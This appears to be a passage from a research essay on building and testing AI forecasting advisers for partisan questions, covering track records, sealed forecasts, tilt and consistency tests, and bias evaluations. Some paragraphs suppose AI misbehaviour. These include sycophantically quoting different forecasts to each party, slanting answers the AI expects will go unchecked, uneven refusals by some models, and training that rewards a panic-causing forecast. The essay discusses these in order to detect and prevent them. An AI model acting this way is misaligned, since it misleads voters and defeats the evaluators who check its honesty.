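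This test costs about 14 cents a year per service, but only 23% of the services that Chauvin and colleagues could reach reveal the probabilities, and the test can't distinguish a new model from new hardware. Changes to a model's instructions matter too. Chauvin and colleagues mention three incidents in 2025 in which Grok ran on X with altered instructions, two of them blamed on rogue employees. An adviser's developer should therefore seal the model version, instructions and search settings along with each forecast, and let outside auditors check that the public is using the same system.

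Keeping one model forever would be a mistake, because newer models tend to forecast better. But Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, argues that evidence about one system doesn't automatically support conclusions about another. Someone has to show that the two match in the relevant ways, or test the new one. A reasonable compromise would be to count the old record as a small number of questions:

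estimated lead = (k × old lead + n × new lead) / (k + n),

where n is the number of questions the new version has answered and k is the weight given to the old record. Suppose the old version beat the market by 0.03 Brier points over 600 questions, and the organisers set k at 60. If the new version does 0.01 worse than the market on its first 40 questions, its estimated lead is

(60 × 0.03 − 40 × 0.01) / 100 = 0.014.

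Once the new version has answered 600 questions, the old record will hardly matter. The organisers could choose k by checking how well the records of earlier versions predicted those of their successors. The rule would fail if the developer replaced the model every few weeks, because most of the estimate would then come from old versions.

A new version should inherit less of the old version's trust on contested claims, because an update could change what the AI tells people about immigration without changing its inflation forecasts. The developer could run both versions side by side for a month and publish every contested question on which they disagree.

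### What an answer should contain

Suppose a voter asks whether Congress should repeal the tariff. The adviser could divide its answer as in this invented example:

| Part of the answer | What the AI tells the voter | Record shown beside it |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast | There is a 38% chance that inflation exceeds 3% this year | 140 price forecasts, with a Brier score of 0.17 (market: 0.18) |
| Conditional forecast | If Congress repeals the tariff, the chance is 31% | 12 settled forecasts of this kind, too few to judge |
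| Causal claim | The tariff probably raised prices by 0.2% to 0.8% | No record, but links to four studies |
| Value judgement | Lower prices may or may not be worth the loss of some factory jobs | None, and the AI gives both cases without choosing |

The "no record" label should be as prominent as the scores. Otherwise, the precise numbers in the first row could make the causal claim look tested too. Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2025) describes a similar tool for tracing claims that lets readers open any statement to see its original sources and how reliable each one is. But in the fact-checking studies, people often didn't open such links.

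It is harder to stop an AI from telling users what they want to hear, because companies may earn more by keeping people engaged than by informing them. An AI could tell Democrats that the chance of high inflation is 60% and Republicans that it is 20%, and neither group would complain. The simplest safeguard is to calculate each forecast before anyone asks and have the chatbot quote it to everyone. The chatbot could still tell one voter "only 38%" and another "as high as 38%". Forethought suggests catching this with flip tests, in which testers change the user's apparent views and keep everything else the same.

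### Who should run it?

A company has the models and the money to build an adviser, but most people in both parties lack confidence that AI companies will act responsibly. Opponents can also attack an adviser by criticizing its owner, as the experiment with warnings about Sam Altman showed.

A public body might do better. Congress set up the Congressional Budget Office in the 1970s so it would not have to depend on the president's staff for budget figures. Because the office doesn't belong to the president, it may avoid some of the distrust that follows each change of administration. But Congress controls its funding, and one party can control both houses. Its projections also generally assume that current law won't change, so they can be hard to score for accuracy when it does.

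With several competing advisers, people would not have to depend on any one owner. However, some advisers might slant their answers to win over one side, like the outlets in the model of Gentzkow and colleagues. Asking them all the same questions would at least make them compete on accuracy.

The most promising arrangement is probably to keep the test separate from the AIs that take it. A body with members from both sides would choose the questions, hold the fingerprints and publish the scores, while several companies' AIs supplied the forecasts. A scandal at one company would leave the other companies' records intact. Partisans could still choose the AI their side prefers, but they would have to ignore a published score to do so.

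### Agreeing on the test or on the answer

Community Notes, the crowdsourced fact-checking system on X, already relies on agreement between opponents. Users write notes that correct misleading posts, and X displays a note only if raters who usually disagree both find it helpful. Andreou and Sirivianos (2026), in *Two Fault Lines*, set out the underlying model, which in words is

predicted rating = overall average + rater's leniency + note's helpfulness + (rater's position × note's position).

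Suppose 80 left-wing and 20 right-wing raters judge two notes. All the left-wing raters and none of the right-wing raters approve of note A, while 75% of each group approve of note B. Note A therefore has higher overall approval, at 80% to 75%. If left-wing raters are placed at −1 and right-wing raters at +1, and the first two terms of the formula are ignored, note A has a helpfulness of 0.5 and a position of −0.5, which gives ratings of 1 from the left and 0 from the right. Note B has a helpfulness of 0.75 and a position of 0. The rule ranks notes mainly by helpfulness, so it favours B.

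X switched from a majority rule to this one in February 2022. Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri (2026), in *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation*, compared 8,805 notes from before and after the change. Contributors became less clearly divided into two camps, although the share of negative interactions between them rose from 32% to 39%. Independent evaluators gave the later notes higher scores on average, but the difference could have been due to chance. Other changes at X may explain some of these results.

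Most notes never win enough agreement to be published. Andreou and Sirivianos report that X publishes 10.85% of them. *Community Notes* (2025) cites a report in which 74% of accurate notes about election misinformation failed to qualify. Notes also appear late, on average 26 hours after the post, according to research that Bertani and colleagues cite.

If an AI's answers needed this kind of approval, it would stay silent on most contested claims. With a forecasting adviser, the two sides need to agree only on the questions and the outcome sources, before anyone knows who will be right. That agreement should be easier to get, but a strict approval rule could still require many extra nominations. If only 10.85% of nominated questions passed, the organisers would need about 5,600 nominations to get 610 questions, the number needed in the earlier example to detect a small difference in skill.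 This is another reason to let each side edit questions but not veto them.

Andreou and Sirivianos also found a second division among raters, besides left and right, which they interpret as trust in institutions. Among heavily rated notes that barely divided left from right, X had published 71.5% of those that were least divisive on this second line and 11.7% of those that were most divisive. A panel of Democrats and Republicans who all trusted official statistics could miss this division and approve outcome sources that many voters in both parties reject.

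Under Forethought's proposal for reliability tracking, a program would score public figures instead of AIs. It would collect a politician's or pundit's past statements, sort them into factual claims, predictions and promises, and check them against primary sources and later events. Voters could then compare the AI's record with the records of people they already listen to.

But nobody agreed on the wording of those statements beforehand, so the program would have to interpret the vague ones. Forethought suggests averaging over the plausible meanings. For disputed facts, it suggests letting users choose which sources to trust. That would probably bring back the original problem, because each side could pick sources that made its own politicians look reliable. Forethought also expects people with bad ratings to attack the system and perhaps set up rival ones.

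### Forecasts that change what they predict

People may act on a forecast in ways that make it wrong or help it come true. If a trusted AI gives a candidate a 90% chance of winning, some supporters may not vote because victory looks safe, and some opponents may stay home because defeat looks certain. In *Superhuman Automated Forecasting*, Phan, Zeng and colleagues (2024) hoped that forecasting AIs would act as neutral third parties in political arguments, but also listed self-fulfilling prophecies among the drawbacks.

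Suppose that publishing a probability of q makes the candidate's real chance 0.8 − 0.2q, because supporters become complacent. If the AI publishes 70%, the chance becomes 66%. If it publishes 66%, the chance becomes 66.8%. A forecast that stays correct after people have read it must satisfy

q = 0.8 − 0.2q,

which gives q ≈ 66.7%. To find this number, the AI would have to predict how voters will respond to its own forecast.

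Some events have more than one self-fulfilling forecast. If an AI forecasts a 5% chance of a bank run, depositors might stay calm, so that the chance really is 5%. If it forecasts 98%, they might panic, so that the chance really is 98%. Both forecasts are calibrated, but the 98% forecast has the better expected Brier score (0.98 × 0.02 ≈ 0.02, compared with 0.05 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05). Training an AI to score well on such questions could therefore reward it for causing a panic.

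Sealed forecasts offer a partial solution. The developer could publish a forecast's fingerprint before an election and reveal the forecast once the polls close, which would test the AI without affecting turnout. But the forecast wouldn't help voters before the election. Both sides could agree in advance which questions to seal and leave most of the others open.

### One question from nomination to score

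In this invented example, Democrats on the question panel nominate "Will tariffs keep inflation high this year?" in January 2027. Republicans object that "high" could mean anything and that nobody can observe what tariffs did to prices. The two sides settle on "Will the consumer price index for December 2027 be more than 3.0% above its level in December 2026, according to the first figure the BLS publishes, without seasonal adjustment?" They name a private price index as the second source, and the lottery selects the question.

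In February, version 4 of the AI gives a 38% chance. The developer seals the forecast with the version number and a random number, and a timestamping authority records the fingerprint. A week later, when the other AIs have sealed their answers, the developer reveals the forecast and technicians from both parties confirm that it matches the fingerprint. In June the developer releases version 5, which gives 33%, but version 4's forecast stays in the record.

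In January 2028 the BLS reports a rise of 3.4%, and the private index shows 3.1%. The answer is yes under both sources, so the organisers publish these scores:

| Version | AI's forecast | Market price when sealed | AI's Brier score | Market's Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 38% | 45% | 0.38 | 0.30 |
| 5 | 33% | 40% | 0.45 | 0.36 |

Both versions did worse than the market, and anyone who later asks the AI about inflation will find these misses in its record. If a voter asks whether the tariff caused the 3.4% rise, the label beside the answer will still be "no record".

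## How could one test whether the adviser is even-handed and whether both sides rely on it?

In the invented inflation example, both versions of the AI put too low a probability on inflation above 3%. With a Republican in the White House, that mistake favours Republicans. A Republican-leaning AI might make it, but so might an unlucky neutral one. The Brier score doesn't show which party an error favours, because squaring the error removes its sign. Evaluators therefore need a separate test of even-handedness, and an experiment to find out whether both sides would rely on the AI.

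### Testing for partisan tilt

Partisan tilt is the average error of a source in the direction that favours one side. To measure it, evaluators code each question so that an outcome of 1 favours one named party, here the Democrats, and calculate

tilt = average of (forecast − outcome).

A positive tilt means that the AI overestimates the chance of good news for Democrats. Suppose it makes these three forecasts:

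| Event that favours Democrats | AI's forecast | Outcome | Forecast − outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| A Democrat wins the governor's race | 60% | No | +0.60 |
| Inflation exceeds 3% under a Republican president | 40% | Yes | −0.60 |
| A Republican tax bill fails | 30% | No | +0.30 |

The average is +0.10, or ten points towards the Democrats, but three questions prove nothing. For an AI with a Brier score of about 0.15, these errors have a standard deviation of about 0.39, the square root of the score. If the questions are independent, a tilt of five points reaches two standard errors when

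n = (2 × 0.39 / 0.05)² ≈ 240.

As with accuracy, evaluators need about twice as many questions for an 80% chance of detecting the tilt.

| True tilt | Questions for two standard errors | Questions for an 80% chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 240 | 480 |
| 3 points | 680 | 1,325 |

A good Brier score does little to rule out a bias toward one side. Adding five percentage points to every correct probability worsens the expected score by only 0.0025 (0.05²), much less than the gaps between leading forecasters.

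Someone also has to decide which party each event favours. The panel that chooses the questions could do this before the AI answers, and leave out of the tilt test any question on which its members disagree. Economic questions need extra care because bad economic news usually hurts the president's party. An AI that is too gloomy about the economy would therefore look biased against whichever party held the presidency. A partisan AI would favour the same party whoever was president, so evaluators would have to test the AI under presidents of both parties to tell the difference.

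An average can also hide bias on individual topics. If the AI leans eight points towards Democrats on immigration and eight points towards Republicans on crime, its overall tilt may be zero. Evaluators could test each topic separately, but each would need its own few hundred questions. With five independent tests and the usual 5% threshold, a neutral AI would also fail at least one 23% of the time.

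Even a clear tilt isn't enough to identify its cause. *Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?* (2026) compared language models' predictions of the 2024 presidential candidates' favourability with actual polls. Many models put Kamala Harris's favourable share at 60–80% or more, when the polls were nearly even. The errors for Donald Trump were 5–10%, and their direction depended on the poll, so the models may have had worse information about Harris rather than a left-wing bias.

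### One election night is a small sample

A single national election doesn't supply all the questions a tilt test needs, even though it settles hundreds of races, because the races aren't independent. The same problem affects tests of accuracy. *Forecasting elections using compartmental models of infection* (2018) points out that a pollster who is wrong in Minnesota may also be wrong in similar states such as Wisconsin. If polls everywhere underestimate Republicans, a neutral AI that relied on them will seem to favour Democrats in race after race.

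Even if the errors in any two races in the same election have a correlation of only 0.1, 50 races provide about as much information as 8.5 independent ones, and 500 races about as much as 9.8. The limit is ten per election, so collecting the equivalent of 240 independent questions from elections alone would take at least 24 elections.

Researchers disagree about how serious this problem is for judging accuracy. Grimmer and colleagues thought that evaluating forecasts could take decades. Berry (2024) replies in *It Is Possible to Evaluate Presidential Forecasts in Less than Millennia* that several statistical methods can do it sooner, and that forecasts which have survived many election cycles are likely to be informative. Berry may be right about accuracy, but a forecaster with a five-point tilt could also survive many cycles, since the tilt barely affects the Brier score. A tilt test should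 therefore draw most of its questions from other subjects, such as court rulings, votes in Congress and economic figures, and spread them over several years.

### Checks that need no outcomes

Evaluators can find some errors immediately, because the probabilities of outcomes that can't both happen must add up to no more than 100%. If an AI gives both the Democrat and the Republican a 60% chance of winning the same election, at least one forecast is wrong. If the AI bet on its own forecasts, someone could sell it two bets for 60 cents each, one paying $1 if the Democrat wins and the other paying $1 if the Republican wins. The seller would collect $1.20 and pay out at most $1.

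Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, turned this idea into ten automatic checks. One requires the probabilities of an event and its opposite to add up to 100%. Another applies to conditional forecasts:

P(A) × P(B if A) = P(A and B).

Suppose an AI gives a Democrat a 50% chance of winning the presidency and a 60% chance of repealing the tariff after a win. It should then give a 30% chance that both happen. This consistency check is particularly useful because many conditional forecasts can never be scored.

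The researchers counted a failure when the inconsistency was at least as bad as giving the two parties a combined 110% chance of winning the presidency. OpenAI's o1-mini failed the check on opposites for 52% of the pairs in one set of questions and 58% in another. Forecasters that did worse on the conditional check also tended to have worse Brier scores, with correlations of 0.71 and 0.92 in the two sets. This is probably partly because better models do better on both.

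Newer models still have this problem. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.1 with web search on ForecastBench questions. Its probabilities for an event and its opposite should have added up to 100%, but the total was typically off by about 22 points (the square root of the average squared error, 0.047). The researchers then trained a small model to read the reasoning behind a group of related forecasts and revise them. This reduced the typical error to about seven points and improved the Brier score by 9.3%. Adjusting only the numbers to make them consistent improved the score by 2.8%.

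Other research is more favourable to the models. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) reports that most models correctly handle markets whose outcomes are mutually exclusive or nested. They may do better when they see all the outcomes together, since the forecaster Yuan and colleagues tested answered each question separately. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) cites a study in which training on forecasting outcomes made a model more consistent, although the researchers hadn't aimed for that.

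An AI can pass consistency checks and still be useless or biased. Paleka and colleagues note that an AI that answers 50% to everything passes several of the checks. One that gives the Democrat 60% and the Republican 40% in every tied race also passes. Failing the checks doesn't prove partisanship either. An AI that gives each party a 60% chance of winning the same race may just be too ready to agree with whatever a question suggests.

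Testers can look for partisanship directly by asking the same question with the parties swapped. They might describe an invented state whose governor has just cut taxes, ask for the chance that unemployment rises within a year, and change only the governor's party. If the AI's answers to the same prompt vary randomly with a standard deviation of ten points, the difference within a pair has a standard deviation of about 14 points. Testers would then need about 90 pairs for an average difference of three points to reach two standard errors, compared with 680 settled forecasts. They could collect the answers in a day.

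Swap tests are harder to interpret when party is real evidence, as it sometimes is. A Democratic and a Republican governor who sign the same tax cut will probably differ in what they do next, so an unbiased AI might reasonably give different answers about them. Swap tests are most convincing when both sides agree beforehand that party shouldn't matter.

*Poli-Bias* (2026) used a similar method, giving models pairs of legally equivalent scenarios about different countries. Two of the Qwen3.5 models rejected the premise for one country but not the other in 22.3% and 14.2% of the pairs, compared with at most 2.8% for the other models. Testers should therefore count refusals as well as compare answers, because if an AI forecasts one party's scandals but declines to discuss the other's, they will have no second forecast to compare with the first.

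### How companies and the government measure bias

AI companies mostly test how a model discusses politics. In *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), Anthropic gave models 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics, such as essays for and against the same policy. Another model graded whether both answers were equally helpful and well argued, whether they acknowledged opposing views, and whether the tested model refused. On the main measure, even-handedness, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Anthropic's two models 94% and 95%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%.

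Anthropic designed this test and used its own model to grade the answers, so it checked the results with GPT-5. The two models agreed on 92% of individual cases, while human graders agreed with each other on 85%. The models disagreed most about Llama 4's answers. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes accepted a pair of answers as even-handed when one sounded helpful but hadn't done what the user asked.

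For OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025), the company wrote about 500 questions on 100 topics. The five questions on each topic ranged from angrily liberal to angrily conservative. A model then graded the answers for five faults:

- dismissing the user's view
- amplifying it
- giving political opinions as the model's own
- covering only one side
- refusing without good reason

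OpenAI found little bias on neutral questions and moderate bias on angry ones. Angry liberal questions had the largest effect. The test left out web search, which is a serious gap for a forecasting adviser because the adviser could pick up a slant from the articles it finds.

Other tests give different impressions of the same companies' models. Khetan and Khetan (2026), in *PoliticsBench*, put eight models through political role-plays and scored them from −100 (right) to 100 (left). Seven leaned left, while Grok averaged −7.8, which was not significantly different from zero. But the three models used as judges scored a deliberately balanced answer at 15.5. If that score were treated as the centre, Claude's 24.8 would be only about 9 points to the left, and Grok would be about 23 points to the right. Yet Americans in the study that Andrew Hall describes judged Grok's answers to be the most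 left-wing. The studies may have used different versions of Grok, but they also measured different things.

*IssueBench* (2025) compared models' positions on 20 issues with those of party voters and found that every model was closer to Democrats. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (Chatterjee, 2026) gave eight models a political questionnaire in different ways and found that the instructions, language and answer format significantly changed their apparent politics. An adviser's critics and defenders could therefore each find a test that supported them, unless the two sides agreed on a test before seeing the results.

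The US government also wants neutral models, but it requires little proof of neutrality. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, December 2025) directs federal agencies to require truthfulness and ideological neutrality in new contracts for language models. Agencies must at least ask sellers for a usage policy, technical documentation, user guides and a way to report biased answers. Asking for the results of bias tests, such as paired political prompts, is optional.

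The General Services Administration, which buys for much of the government, has since softened the language. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, reports that the agency's October 2026 contract clause dropped a ban on building in "partisan or ideological judgments". Contractors must instead make "reasonable efforts" to keep answers factual, and report within seven days any change that materially increases bias. The government may also run its own automated tests for bias and truthfulness. Independent testing is better than a seller's assurances, but many Democrats would probably doubt a certificate of neutrality from an administration that titled its order on the subject "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government".

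### Balanced answers can be inaccurate

None of these tests compares an AI's forecasts with what later happened. Suppose the evidence gives an 85% chance that inflation will exceed 3%. An AI that presents both sides at equal length and forecasts 50% might do very well on a test of balance, but its expected Brier score would be 0.25, worse than the score of about 0.13 for an AI that forecast 85%. Developers who trained a model only for balance might push its forecasts towards 50%.

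An AI that is polite to everyone and writes equally good essays for both parties would pass the essay test even if it added five points to every forecast that favours Democrats. An AI with no tilt in its forecasts might still write contemptuous replies to conservative users, who would then have good reason to stop consulting it. As OpenAI points out, an answer can also be biased by what it emphasises or leaves out, even when each fact in it is correct. An adviser's developers should publish its forecast tilt and its scores for balance separately, because a good result on one can't make up for a bad result on the other.

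### Scoring a random sample later

An AI could still pass all these tests and slant the answers it expects nobody to check. One way to discourage this is to seal every answer, and only then hold a lottery to decide which ones to investigate. Suppose the AI slants 20 answers and each answer has a 10% chance of selection. The chance that the organisers score at least one slanted answer is

1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 88%.

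If the AI slants only five, the chance is 41%.

The score on a single answer is only weak evidence that the answer was slanted. Suppose the true chance of an event is 50% and the AI says 70%. The event will fail to happen half the time, but events honestly forecast at 70% also fail to happen 30% of the time. Someone who thought there was a 10% chance that the answer was slanted should raise that to only about 16% if the event doesn't happen. To detect a pattern of slant, the organisers would have to collect many such answers and apply the tilt test.

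Random scoring may be more useful in training. If developers score a random tenth of the answers and count each one ten times, the expected total is the same as if they scored every answer. A model that can't predict which answers will be scored then gets its best expected score by giving honest probabilities on all of them. This would reduce the gap between questions whose outcomes are easy to check and the rest, a gap that could lead a model to become selectively honest.

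The method still needs something to score the answers against. For a claim about what the tariff did to prices, the organisers could pay for a new study by researchers both sides had accepted in advance. The AI would be rewarded for predicting the study's conclusion rather than the truth, so if the researchers shared a bias, the AI would learn it.

### An experiment on reliance

Showing that an AI is even-handed doesn't show that anyone will rely on it. To test this, researchers could show people a real track record and then an unwelcome answer, in four steps:

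1. They ask Republicans and Democrats about a contested claim on which the AI disagrees with them. For Republicans it might be that foreigners pay for tariffs, and for Democrats that rent control makes housing more affordable.
2. They show a randomly chosen half of the participants the AI's full record, including its misses. The other half read a description of the AI that is equally long but contains no scores.
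3. They give everyone the AI's answer as a bare probability, without arguments.
4. They ask about the claim again, and let participants choose between the AI and other sources for help with another contested question. A month later, they repeat both measurements.

The experiment by DiGiuseppe and Robison is a good template because it used random assignment and economic beliefs that people actually held. But ChatGPT gave arguments for its position in that experiment, and leaving them out would make it clearer that any extra change of mind comes from the track record.

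Two more groups would help interpret the results. One would see the real record of a less accurate AI that gives the same answer about the claim. If people trusted both AIs equally, they would be responding to being shown a record, not to how accurate the AI was. The other group would see the good record followed by an answer that suits their side, to check whether people use a record only to justify what they already believe.

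To have an 80% chance of detecting that the record shifts beliefs by 0.2 standard deviations, the two main groups need a total of

4 × (2.8 / 0.2)² ≈ 780 people.

Detecting a difference of 0.2 between the parties takes about 3,100 participants, four times as many as detecting an overall effect of that size. Each party's effect comes from only half the participants, which doubles its variance, and subtracting one effect from the other doubles the variance again. The extra groups would add to these numbers, but asking participants about the claim beforehand reduces them. If their earlier and later answers have a correlation of 0.6, about 500 participants would be enough to detect the overall effect and about 2,000 to detect the difference.

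DiGiuseppe and Robison had 2,144 participants in four groups, with roughly 1,070 in the two groups they compared by party. By the same calculation, ignoring the precision they gained from earlier answers, a party difference had to be at least 0.34 standard deviations for them to have an 80% chance of detecting it. So although they found no significant difference, there could still be a fairly large one.

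Researchers should decide in advance how they will interpret each result:

| Result | What it would suggest |
|---|---|
| The good record moves both parties towards the unwelcome answer, and the change lasts a month | Strong evidence for transfer |
| People rate the AI as more accurate but don't change their beliefs about the claim | Evidence against transfer, because they accept the record and deny its relevance |
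| The record adds weight only to welcome answers | Evidence against transfer, and a sign that records could increase polarization |
| One party responds and the other doesn't | Transfer on one side only, which might widen the gap in whom people trust |
| People respond equally to good and poor records | Evidence that scores impress people whether or not they are good |

A null result would also be informative if the study were large enough. With 3,100 people in the two main groups, the margin of error for each party would be about 0.1 standard deviations. An estimate near zero would then rule out all but a small effect from viewing a record once, though people who watched an AI succeed for years might respond more.

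Researchers could also vary what the record is about. If accurate forecasts of employment and prices changed people's minds about tariffs, but accurate football forecasts did not, people would be trusting the AI for a good reason. If the football forecasts changed minds just as much, the AI would have won trust that its record didn't justify.
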